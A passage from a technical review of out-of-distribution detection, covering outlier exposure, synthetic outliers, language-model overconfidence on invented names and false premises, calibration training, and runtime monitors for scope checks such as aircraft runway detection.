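Hendrycks and colleagues also tried noise, in the form of distorted images. The classifier quickly memorised the pattern and detected new outliers no better than before. They had much more success with large, varied collections of real data. For the house-number and CIFAR networks they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. For a network that recognised 365 kinds of scene, they used ImageNet's 22,000 classes without the standard thousand. These are some of the results, with MSP as the detector:

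| Known classes | Test outliers | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Icons and emojis | 96.4% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 91.8% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 71.4% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4% | 75.7% |
| 365 kinds of scene | Textures | 66.6% | 91.4% |
| 365 kinds of scene | 69 other kinds of scene | 61.5% | 63.1% |

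The training outliers don't have to look like the test outliers. Natural photographs helped a network trained on house numbers reject emojis, and pictures of objects helped a network trained on scenes reject textures. Exposure to Wikipedia sentences also helped a classifier of newsgroup posts detect text from ten other sources, including emails, film reviews and image captions, raising its average score from 82.7% to 97.7%.

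The failures came when the new classes were close to the known ones. A scene classifier can learn to reject pictures of objects by checking whether an image shows a scene at all, but that check doesn't help with a new kind of scene. The CIFAR-100 result is harder to explain. Both CIFAR datasets came from 80 Million Tiny Images. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images, but the rest of the collection probably had many similar pictures of animals and vehicles. It may also have had many pictures of CIFAR-100's classes, which would have taught the network to be uncertain about images from both datasets.

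The variety of the example outliers mattered more than their number. Using 50,000 of the 80 million images worked almost as well as using more. When Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 network to outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes, the area under its precision-recall curve averaged 78.5%. With 30 classes it was 85.1%, and adding more barely helped.

The outliers should also be fairly close to the known data, so that the network can't separate them by a superficial cue. In the text experiments, editing the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the in-distribution text improved detection significantly. However, giving more weight to the most difficult outliers improved detection of the hardest test cases but made detection of noise slightly worse.

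### Outlier exposure in OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues kept the classes in the training outliers separate from those in the test outliers. For the CIFAR networks, the training outliers were images from 597 ImageNet classes. For the network trained to classify 200 ImageNet classes, they came from the other 800 of the standard 1,000 classes.

| Known classes | Near-OOD, MSP | Near-OOD, outlier exposure | Far-OOD, MSP | Far-OOD, outlier exposure |
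|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 94.8% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 88.3% | 77.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 83.3% | 84.8% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

Outlier exposure had the best near-OOD score of any method in the benchmark on all three datasets. On each dataset, at least one method that used no outliers beat it on far-OOD images. ASH, for example, reached 93.9% on the 200 ImageNet classes. Three other methods that trained on the same outliers did worse than outlier exposure on near-OOD images for both CIFAR datasets.

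Zhang and colleagues conclude that training outliers help mainly when they resemble the test outliers. One of the two near-OOD test sets for the CIFAR networks was Tiny ImageNet, which, like the training outliers, comes from ImageNet. The networks could therefore have learned to recognise features common to ImageNet pictures, such as the effects of shrinking them, without learning much about new classes in general.

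The averages could still reflect a resemblance between the training outliers and some of the test outliers. A CIFAR-100 detector would reach the 88.3% average if it separated Tiny ImageNet perfectly and scored 76.6% on CIFAR-10, which is close to the 75.7% that Hendrycks and colleagues found for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Resemblance doesn't explain all of the improvement, though, because the far-OOD score for CIFAR-10 rose by more than five points on digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

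The ImageNet result suggests that resemblance between the training and test outliers isn't enough either. One of the near-OOD sets, SSB-hard, comes from the larger ImageNet collection, so it has much in common with the training outliers, but the ID photographs do too. The network therefore had to separate the known classes from the outliers by content alone, and the gain was only 1.5 points.

*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) controls the source of the outliers by taking both the 100 known classes and the 800 outlier classes from ImageNet. Outlier exposure reached an average AUROC of 85.8%. A newer method, RecOE, reached 80.8% but improved FPR95 from 69.2% to 63.6%, so which method is better depends on the measure. The comparison includes no network trained without outliers, so it doesn't show how much either method gained from them.

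*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a stricter test for sensor readings and other sequences of measurements. It divides the OOD datasets into two groups, trains on outliers from one group, and tests on the other. This is closer to real use, where an engineer doesn't know what inputs will arrive. However, the groups differ in size as well as in kind, so a poor result could also come from having too few training outliers.

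### Effects on unusual ID inputs

Outlier exposure lowers accuracy on ordinary test images only slightly. In OpenOOD v1.5, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.1% to 94.6%. The drop can be much larger on familiar objects with an unfamiliar appearance. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with the same 597 outlier classes, and its accuracy on images with covariate shifts was more than 10% lower than that of a standard network. Detection improved on most of the new classes they tried, but not on handwritten digits.

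They blame the training objective, which makes the network uncertain about a large and varied set of inputs. A system that has to keep working when the weather or camera changes could lose more from this uncertainty than it gains from better detection.

Networks trained with outlier exposure can also confuse rare classes with outliers. Wang and colleagues trained networks on a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. The average AUROC of outlier exposure fell from 96.7% to 89.9%, though this was still far better than plain MSP, which fell from 85.9% to 72.3%. In the network's features, the rare classes overlapped heavily with the outliers, while the common ones stayed separate. A medical classifier with this problem might reject the rare diseases it was built to recognise.

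### When the outlier classes are known

Fort and colleagues got much better results from very few examples. They started with their best pre-trained network, which already separated CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 96.2%. They trained a simple classifier on its features, with 110 outputs, one for each class in the two datasets. The OOD score was based on the total probability of the 100 known classes. The AUROC rose to 98.7% with one image from each CIFAR-10 class, ten images in all, and to 99.5% with ten images per class.

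These examples came from the same ten classes as the test outliers, so the network only had to recognise classes such as frogs and trucks from one example of each, rather than detect something unforeseen. This is ordinary few-shot classification, and the network was well suited to it because it had probably seen frogs and trucks during pre-training. The experiment doesn't show how the network would handle outliers from a class outside those ten.

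The difference is clearest in their test on the bacterial DNA that Ren and colleagues used. Training on ten fragments from each of the 60 classes discovered after 2016 raised the AUROC from about 77% to 86%, but nobody building the classifier before those discoveries could have had them.

Even the names of the outlier classes make detection much easier. CLIP distinguished CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 outliers with an AUROC of about 95% when given the CIFAR-10 class names, but only 69.5% without them. When the outliers were house numbers, adding the word "number" raised the AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%.

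*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant diseases, treats a detector with an explicit outlier class as a sort of upper bound, achievable when engineers know and can label the OOD data in advance, as they sometimes can. Fort and colleagues suggest adding each outlier to the training data once someone has found it, so that the system recognises similar cases later, though this does not help with the first outlier of each kind.

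### Synthetic outliers

If no suitable outliers exist, engineers can try to generate them. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) explains that outliers too close to the real data are impossible to separate from it, and that the network learns little from outliers too far away because they are so easy to separate.

One approach is to create outliers by moving real examples away from their class. *BOOD* (2025) changes the internal features of an ID image step by step in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss. After the predicted class switches, it continues for a fixed number of steps and then turns the features back into an image. A weakness is that the far side of the boundary may belong to another known class. If the network was trained on cats and dogs, for example, an altered cat could become an ordinary dog instead of an outlier.

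Early synthetic outliers were much less useful than real ones. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a method that trains an image generator to produce examples near the classifier's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, this method raised the average AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and further training on real outliers raised it to 97.2%.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used an image generator to make outliers from ImageNet photographs. A language model that accepts images first lists everything in a photograph except its main subject. For a panda, the list might be bamboo, leaves and a railing. The image generator then repaints the photograph using the list. An ordinary ImageNet classifier computes the energy score of the result, and the method uses this score to adjust the generator's starting noise. After three rounds, the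 surroundings have replaced the panda, but the picture keeps its original style.

The researchers used about 50,000 of these images to adjust NegLabel, the CLIP detector that compares images with words far from the known classes. Their version is called SynOOD:

| Test outliers | NegLabel | SynOOD |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (species) | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| SUN (scenes) | 95.5% | 95.8% |
| Places (scenes) | 91.6% | 97.4% |
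| Textures | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| OpenOOD, far | 94.3% | 96.2% |
| OpenOOD, near | 75.5% | 77.6% |

How the training images were made affected the results. NegLabel averaged 94.2% on the first four test sets. Training on pictures generated directly from NegLabel's words raised the average to 95.0%, and training on the repainted photographs raised it to 97.0%.

Although the method targets outliers near the boundary, its largest gains were on scenes and textures, and scores on near-OOD images improved by only about two points. InterNeg, which improves the choice of words and needs no synthetic images, reached 82.2% on a similar near-OOD test. Repainting may partly explain why the gains were largest on scenes and textures. A photograph with the panda removed and the bamboo kept shows a background without a subject, so it might prepare a detector for scenes and textures, but it offers less help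 with another species of bear. This can't be the whole explanation, because SUN also consists of scenes and its score hardly changed.

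## How confident are language models on questions beyond their knowledge?

An engineer who trains a network on CIFAR-10 can pick outliers from outside its ten classes, but a language model has no fixed list of classes. Pretraining teaches it to predict text from a large part of the public web, and fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller set of example requests and answers. A question can be unusual in wording or topic and still have an answer that the model can work out from its training text. Most developers of commercial models don't publish that text, so outsiders usually can't check whether it contained a particular fact.

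Language models are trained in two stages, pretraining and fine-tuning, and an input can be "out-of-distribution" for either one. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, note that models tend to produce nonsense when a request is unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. When a request looks ordinary but needs facts that pretraining did not supply, models tend to give plausible but false answers, which are much harder to notice.

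Researchers therefore use stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs:

- invented entities, such as a festival whose name the researchers made up;
- false premises, where the question takes something untrue for granted;
- facts from after the training cutoff, the date at which the training text ends;
- rare languages, in which the model has read little;
- tasks unlike those on which developers trained the model's confidence estimate.

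Questions about invented entities or with false premises are practical tests because the right response is always to decline or to challenge the question. A model that gives the founding date of an invented festival is certainly wrong, whereas a classifier trained on film reviews may be right about Yelp reviews.

### Three kinds of confidence

Suppose a model has to choose the capital of Australia from Sydney (A), Canberra (B), Melbourne (C) and Perth (D). There are at least three ways to measure its confidence.

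The *token probability* comes from the softmax over possible next tokens. If Canberra is option B and the model gives "B" a probability of 70%, then its confidence in Canberra is 70%, just as the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is an image classifier's confidence in "cat". This works less well for free text, because "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" split the probability even though they give the same answer. P(True), a method from the 2022 paper *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by Saurav Kadavath and other researchers, avoids this problem. The model is given a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct, and its confidence is the probability it gives the token "true".

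A *stated percentage* is ordinary output. When a user asks how sure the model is, it writes "95%", and that number need not match the 70%.

A *trained estimate* is also a written number, but training has rewarded the model for making it accurate. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, used the reward

1 − (p − c)²,

where p is the confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gets 60% of some kind of question right, stating 60% earns 0.76 on average and stating 99% earns 0.61, so exaggeration costs it reward.

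These measures can differ widely for the same model. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested three 2024 models on science questions ranging from high-school to expert level. Llama-3-70B answered 90% of the high-school biology questions correctly, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 2 points. On expert physics, it answered 35% correctly and the gap was 47 points, so its stated confidence was around 80%. On the same physics questions, the gap was 26 points for its token probabilities and 17 points when the researchers asked it to estimate how many of ten questions it could answer, without answering them.

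### Overconfidence on ordinary questions

Much of the evidence on language-model overconfidence comes from ordinary test questions, which may be hard without being unfamiliar to the model. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the roughly three-billion-parameter model that Apple lets outside developers build into apps on its devices. They asked it 2,900 trivia and exam questions and had it state its confidence in each answer, which averaged 98.8%. In 67.9% of cases, it gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 80%.

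The model's stated confidence was slightly worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 47.1%, and three other small models scored between 47% and 52%. A classifier that used 15 features of each confident answer visible to users, including its length and any hedging, reached an AUROC of only 54.8%. These questions weren't chosen for being unfamiliar, so the result shows general miscalibration but doesn't measure how confidence changes as questions move away from the training data.

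Miscalibration also depends on whose answer the model is judging. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models multiple-choice questions, each with an answer already filled in. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. The researchers did this for all four options, so most of the replies attributed to the model were wrong and many were not what it would have chosen.

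Attributing an answer to the model raised its confidence in that answer by an average of 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 points with a stated percentage, and 26.8 points on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2's confidence also rose, by 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidences for them should total no more than 100%. Depending on the measure, they totaled 198% to 315% when the answers were framed as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when the user supplied them.

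Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is in that answer. This made its stated confidences more accurate, partly by lowering ones that were too high. The questions came from standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic, so the result is evidence of general miscalibration.

The same study compared each model before and after fine-tuning. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap between token probability and accuracy rose from 6.6 to 11.8 points after fine-tuning, and to 16.7 points when the question was also in the usual chat format. All six models became more accurate and less well calibrated.

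Tests in other languages come only somewhat closer to unfamiliar inputs. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, had models answer exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, using phrases such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure". GPT-4o was wrong in 11% of its strongly worded English answers and 18% of its strongly worded Mandarin ones. It used strong wording for 80% of answers in Mandarin and 42% in English, although it was less accurate in Mandarin. Part of that difference reflects how people speak, since Mandarin speakers also tend to use stronger wording. None of the five languages is rare, so the study doesn't show how models behave in a language that barely appears in their training data.

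### Invented names and false premises

In their audit of Apple's model, Pandey and colleagues also tested unfamiliar inputs. They wrote 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about a property of something that doesn't exist, and mixed in 150 answerable ones. The model gave a confident answer to 69.1% of the false-premise questions and refused only 0.7% of the answerable ones.

The other small models invented answers much less often, at rates of 26.4%, 12.7% and 7.3%, even though their stated confidence was about as uninformative as that of Apple's model. Declining bad questions and stating sensible confidence in an answer therefore seem to be partly separate abilities.

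*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is a much larger test, with over 60,000 invented names. A program made the names by recombining pieces of real ones, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry" and producing events such as the "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival". It kept only names with no exact match in 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books and academic papers. Another language model then classified each response as an abstention or not.

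The table gives the share of invented terms for which a model did not abstain, sorted by what the question asked about:

| Model | Whether it exists | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% | 5.9% | 21.5% |
| Qwen 3, 8B | 4.9% | 9.1% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (medium reasoning) | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% | 43.9% |
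| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |

Most of these models could reject an invented term when asked directly whether it existed, but they did worse when the question's wording implied that it did. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 2.8% of the terms as real but gave meanings for 35.0%, so lack of information can't explain most of those answers.

The figures for meaning probably overstate the problem. One invented term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis a real skin condition, so a model that explains the phrase as a skin reaction to the drug has made a reasonable guess. The term gives no similar basis for naming a place of discovery, so the date and place columns are stronger evidence of overconfidence.

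Larger models did not reliably do better. The larger Llama model answered more questions about meaning, dates and places than the smaller one. Fine-tuning on a specialist subject had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma cut the average rate on invented medical terms from 90.1% to 47.2%, but a legal version of Mistral raised the rate on invented legal terms from 63.8% to 89.7%. Some of the best results also reflect general caution, because the models that abstained most on invented names tended to abstain more on common real ones too.

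Few users will ask about invented subjects such as entermolecule chemistry, so testing models on them matters mainly if the results predict behaviour on obscure things that exist. Jung and Gonen compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, and found that the rates for invented names correlated more strongly with those for rare real names (0.76) than with those for common ones (0.32). That makes invented names a fair substitute for rare ones, at least for comparing models.

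PhantomBench counts answers and does not measure stated confidence, so it captures overconfidence only in the sense of answering when the model should decline. The newest commercial models it covers are Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, which Google has since replaced, so its rates may not hold for newer systems. Jung and Gonen observed that commercial chatbots often search the web before answering, and that finding no results often led them to abstain.

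Developers can check whether a model is guessing without a search engine by asking it the same question several times. Its answers tend to vary more when it is guessing than when it has learned the fact well. Pandey and colleagues took five answers per question from Apple's model and made the system abstain when the answers differed too much. On 76 false-premise questions, this reduced the number of confidently invented answers from 57 to 2.

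On 103 ordinary questions, the method reduced the share answered wrongly with high confidence from 57.3% to 4.9%, and accuracy on the questions still answered rose from 42.7% to 82.8%. But the system answered only 29 questions, and the number of right answers fell from 44 to 24. The method also takes five times the computation and can't detect a mistake that the model repeats every time.

### A trained estimate on new tasks

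A model trained to report its confidence may give reliable estimates only on the kind of task used in training. Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with numerical answers. They then tested the models' confidence estimates on GPQA (expert science), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SimpleQA (difficult factual questions).

The CALIBER method trains a model to state its confidence twice. Before reasoning, the model estimates its chance of solving the problem, and training compares this estimate with the share of its sampled attempts that succeed. After answering, it estimates the chance that its answer is right, and training compares this with the result. The table uses the second estimate to compare a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CALIBER to the same model trained only to get answers right. Calibration error is the average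 gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Test | Accuracy with CALIBER | Calibration error, ordinary training | Calibration error, CALIBER | AUROC, ordinary training | AUROC, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 78.0% | 21.1% | 2.8% | 50.2% | 80.6% |
| TriviaQA | 63.0% | 31.7% | 8.2% | 67.4% | 80.9% |
| GPQA | 38.2% | 60.9% | 9.3% | 50.3% | 58.5% |
| SimpleQA | 5.0% | 78.9% | 29.6% | 62.7% | 66.9% |

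The training used only mathematics but carried over to new tasks better than one might expect. The model was still poorly calibrated on SimpleQA, where its accuracy was 5.0% and its calibration error was 29.6%. These figures imply an average confidence of around 35% if all of the calibration error came from overconfidence.

On GPQA, the confidence values were roughly right on average but were hardly higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. The larger model did better on GPQA, with a calibration error of 2.5% and an AUROC of 73.1%, but its calibration error on SimpleQA was worse, at 39.9%.

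A model can also have a low calibration error when its stated confidence does not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. With one of the competing methods, the larger model had an error of only 2.3% on mathematics, but its AUROC was 50.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The model had learned to state nearly the same confidence for every problem, and that confidence matched its overall accuracy.

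CALIBER tests its confidence estimate on tasks that differ from those used to train it, so the tests are out-of-distribution for the estimate. They don't show whether the facts were missing from the model's pretraining data. A TriviaQA question, for example, may be about something the model has read many times.

### Why training encourages guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers reward models for bluffing. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

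Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and subtract t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its average score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 80%, a wrong answer costs 4 points, the same penalty that Kang, Setlur and colleagues used when they made abstention the default on CIFAR-10.

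This is an argument about incentives, and an experiment by Kang, Wallace and colleagues supports it. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards, to fine-tune Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. In one version abstaining also lost 3 points, and in another it cost nothing. A random guess among four options earns an average of

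0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 3 = −1.75,

which is better than losing 3 points and worse than losing none. As questions became less familiar, the model with the penalty for abstaining increasingly guessed at random, while the model that could abstain freely did so more often. The researchers measured unfamiliarity by how badly the model had done on each question before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on example answers has a similar effect. When an example requires a fact that the model did not learn in pretraining, the model has difficulty learning how the answer relates to the question. It can still reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like. Kang, Wallace and colleagues propose that the model falls back on a guess based on this pattern whenever a question is unfamiliar. This guess corresponds to the best constant prediction for image classifiers, except that it depends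 only on the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples.

One test used a set of multiple-choice examples in which the answers to unfamiliar questions had been changed to B or C, in equal numbers. The model's predictions moved towards half B and half C on new unfamiliar questions, but it still favoured the right letter on familiar ones.

One study fine-tuned language models on trivia questions. When every training example had its true answer, the models gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When the unfamiliar examples were labelled "I don't know", the models abstained more often as questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were spread at random over all the examples, the models abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions. A developer who fine-tunes a model on accurate but obscure facts may therefore be teaching it to give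 specific answers without any basis for them.

Some errors arise even before fine-tuning. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can't work it out and must have read it. Kalai and colleagues proved that, with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate on facts like this after pretraining is at least

s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures a form of miscalibration. For birthdays m is 364, so if s is 20% and N is 100 million, the bound is 18.0% minus δ.

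The share of facts that appear only once in the training data estimates how often a new question will concern a fact missing from that data, a technique that goes back to Alan Turing. The model doesn't necessarily get the facts that appear once wrong. The proof also doesn't make false answers inevitable, since a model that always writes "I don't know" makes no errors. But such a model has a large δ, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero.

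### Signals for known and unknown names

A model needs some internal sign that a name is unknown to decline a question about an unknown person. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a sign in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong.

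Across all four categories, some features responded almost only to known names and others almost only to unknown ones. In the smaller model, one feature responded to "Michael Jordan" and another to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The researchers also tested 283 song titles released after the models' training cutoff. On these titles, the features for unknown names were active more often and the features for known names less often. This is a direct test on facts the models are unlikely to have seen, though a new song can share its title with an old one.

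Ferrando and colleagues then changed the features' activity while the model answered questions. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the smaller model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and could make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced them only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it otherwise declined to discuss.

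The experiment tested random features as a comparison, so the effect did not come merely from disturbing the network. But the changes were about twice the size of the model's normal internal activity, and the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment therefore shows more clearly that these features can control refusal than how much they control it in normal use.

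The features came from the model before fine-tuning, when it had not yet learned to decline questions. Fine-tuning seems to have connected this existing signal to declining. The unknown-name feature also weakened the parts of the network that normally retrieve facts about a name.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a refusal response that is active by default, and that features for known entities suppress it. They suggested that false answers often arise when this suppression misfires. A name might be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even though the model has not learned the fact in question.

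This could help explain the PhantomBench results, because its names consist of familiar parts such as "Melbourne", "short film" and "festival". A recognition signal that responds to those parts could lead a model to answer. This would be the same weakness that the familiarity hypothesis predicts for image classifiers. Nobody has yet traced the signals on PhantomBench's names, so the connection remains a guess.

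### Do models act on their own uncertainty?

Kadavath and other researchers claimed in the title of a 2022 paper that language models mostly know what they know. Researchers have since tested whether models also use this knowledge when deciding whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the token probability of its choice. After temperature scaling on separate questions, these probabilities could be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 90%. The percentages stated by the small models in the Apple audit were far less reliable for this purpose, though the questions and models differ.

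GPT-4o was then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. Its earlier confidence was a much better predictor of when it would abstain than the question's difficulty or subject matter. When its confidence was 77%, it was about equally likely to answer or abstain.

GPT-4o was less impressive at deciding when to abstain. It got 637 of 1,000 questions right when it had to answer them all. With the option to abstain, it answered 434 and got 300 right, so its accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. Abstaining avoided 229 errors but lost 337 right answers. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 90%, so answering the 434 questions where they were highest should have given considerably better accuracy. The model's choices evidently reflected its confidence only in part.

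Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence affects how often it abstains by altering the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They compared its activity on questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with its activity on questions where that preference was weak, and used the difference to push the model towards high or low confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. Because the comparison involved abstention, the difference may partly represent readiness to abstain as well as confidence in the answer.

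All 1,000 questions had a correct answer among the options, so the study tests uncertainty about real facts, not invented ones. The models were told that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry. Llama 3.1 70B still abstained on only 4% of the questions, too few for the researchers to include it in their analysis.

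## How well do learned detectors keep a system within its intended scope?

A developer tests an AI system on some range of inputs and approves it for that range. A scope detector then checks whether the system may act on each new input or must fall back, for example by passing the input to a person or returning a standard refusal message. OOD detectors seem suited to this job, but "within scope" can mean several things, and a detector built for one meaning can fail at another.

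### Three targets

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish three targets for a system that finds the runway in camera images while an aircraft is landing:

- The *operating conditions* are the circumstances that the designers specified. They include clear daylight, a fully visible runway and an approach no more than 4 degrees to either side of the centre line.
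- The *training data* define what is familiar, as in ordinary OOD detection.
- The *model scope* consists of the inputs on which the model is right. All other inputs are *out-of-model-scope*.

An image can be inside one of these boundaries and outside another, as in these invented cases:

| Input | Meets operating conditions | Resembles training data | Model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight approach to a desert runway, when all the training runways were in green country | Yes | No | Yes |
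| Approach from 6 degrees to one side, when the training images included such angles | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary approach in which the model mistakes a road for the runway | Yes | Yes | No |

The approach from 6 degrees is realistic. Before training, Dario and colleagues removed the images that lay outside the specified distances and angles, which made up over a third of their initial training set.

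The gap between what a detector flags and what is out of scope can be even wider for language models. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare-policy chatbot that writes Python code on request. The request is out of scope only because the developer limited the chatbot to healthcare policy. The underlying model has probably been trained on a lot of Python, and its code may well be correct, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs or errors would probably not flag the request.

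### Perfect OOD detection and missed errors

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that safety monitors should aim at the model's errors, and that OOD detection is only a stand-in for this. If f(x) is the network's answer to an input x and Ω(x) the correct one, the model scope is the set

{x : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

This set is specific to one network. Another network trained on the same data will make different mistakes and so have a different scope.

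One experiment illustrates the difference by brightening CIFAR-10 photographs. The network's accuracy was 93.7% on the originals and fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness increased. This decline does not show at what point the photographs become OOD. The network still recognised one cat at the highest brightness but mistook an unaltered frog for a ship.

Guérin and colleagues then asked how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number images as training data, and paired each with nine OOD sets: three of new classes, three of brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three of images altered by adversarial attacks. They ran each pairing on two networks, for a total of 54 tests. Because they knew which images were OOD, they simulated the perfect detector by flagging all of them.

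In tests with new classes, the perfect detector's median recall was below 93%, so it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of these tests. All the missed errors were on in-distribution images. Recall was lower for altered and attacked images, and the detector also rejected many correct answers.

The 93% figure depends on how many OOD images the test contains. Suppose a network misclassifies 630 of 10,000 ordinary photographs, and the test adds 10,000 images of new classes, all of which the network gets wrong. A perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. If the test adds only 100 such images, the same detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%. A system that rarely receives images of new classes will make most of its errors on familiar classes, where OOD detection does not help.

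The study also compared six real monitors, including MSP, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance, and their ranking changed with the target. Outside-the-Box, which rejects an input if its features fall outside the ranges seen in training, was clearly the most cautious monitor when the target was errors, but not when it was OOD images. For the monitors that needed a threshold, the researchers chose the one that best balanced precision and recall, which an engineer wouldn't know in advance.

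A monitor meant to catch a network's errors shouldn't learn from examples that the network got wrong. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these tended to have unusual features that widened the ranges the monitor accepted. Leaving out such images raised the average recall of a simple version of the Outside-the-Box monitor from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

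### Monitors for aircraft landing

Dario and colleagues built one monitor for each of their three targets. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against fixed rules. The second measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and flagged values that were extreme relative to the training data. The third, a version of Outside-the-Box, compared the network's internal features with those from correct detections.

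The network had learned from synthetic images of 22 runways, and the test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 others. By a strict standard of accuracy, it was wrong on 20.2% of them. All figures in the table are shares of the whole test set:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Position rules | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image statistics | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
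| Internal features | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they did so by rejecting about 41% of all images. They caught errors on 9.7% of images, not much more than the 8.2% that rejecting the same number at random would have caught. The error rate among accepted images was 17.7%, compared with 20.2% without any monitor.

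The internal features were the most informative. The network was wrong on about 38% of the images that this monitor flagged, compared with about 22% for each of the other monitors, which is barely above the network's overall error rate. That comparison is an unfair test of the position rules, though, because the system should hand over an image from outside the approved conditions even if the network is right.

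In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the images without changing the position data. The rules therefore could not notice anything, and only the two learned monitors were tested. These are four of the fifteen corruptions:

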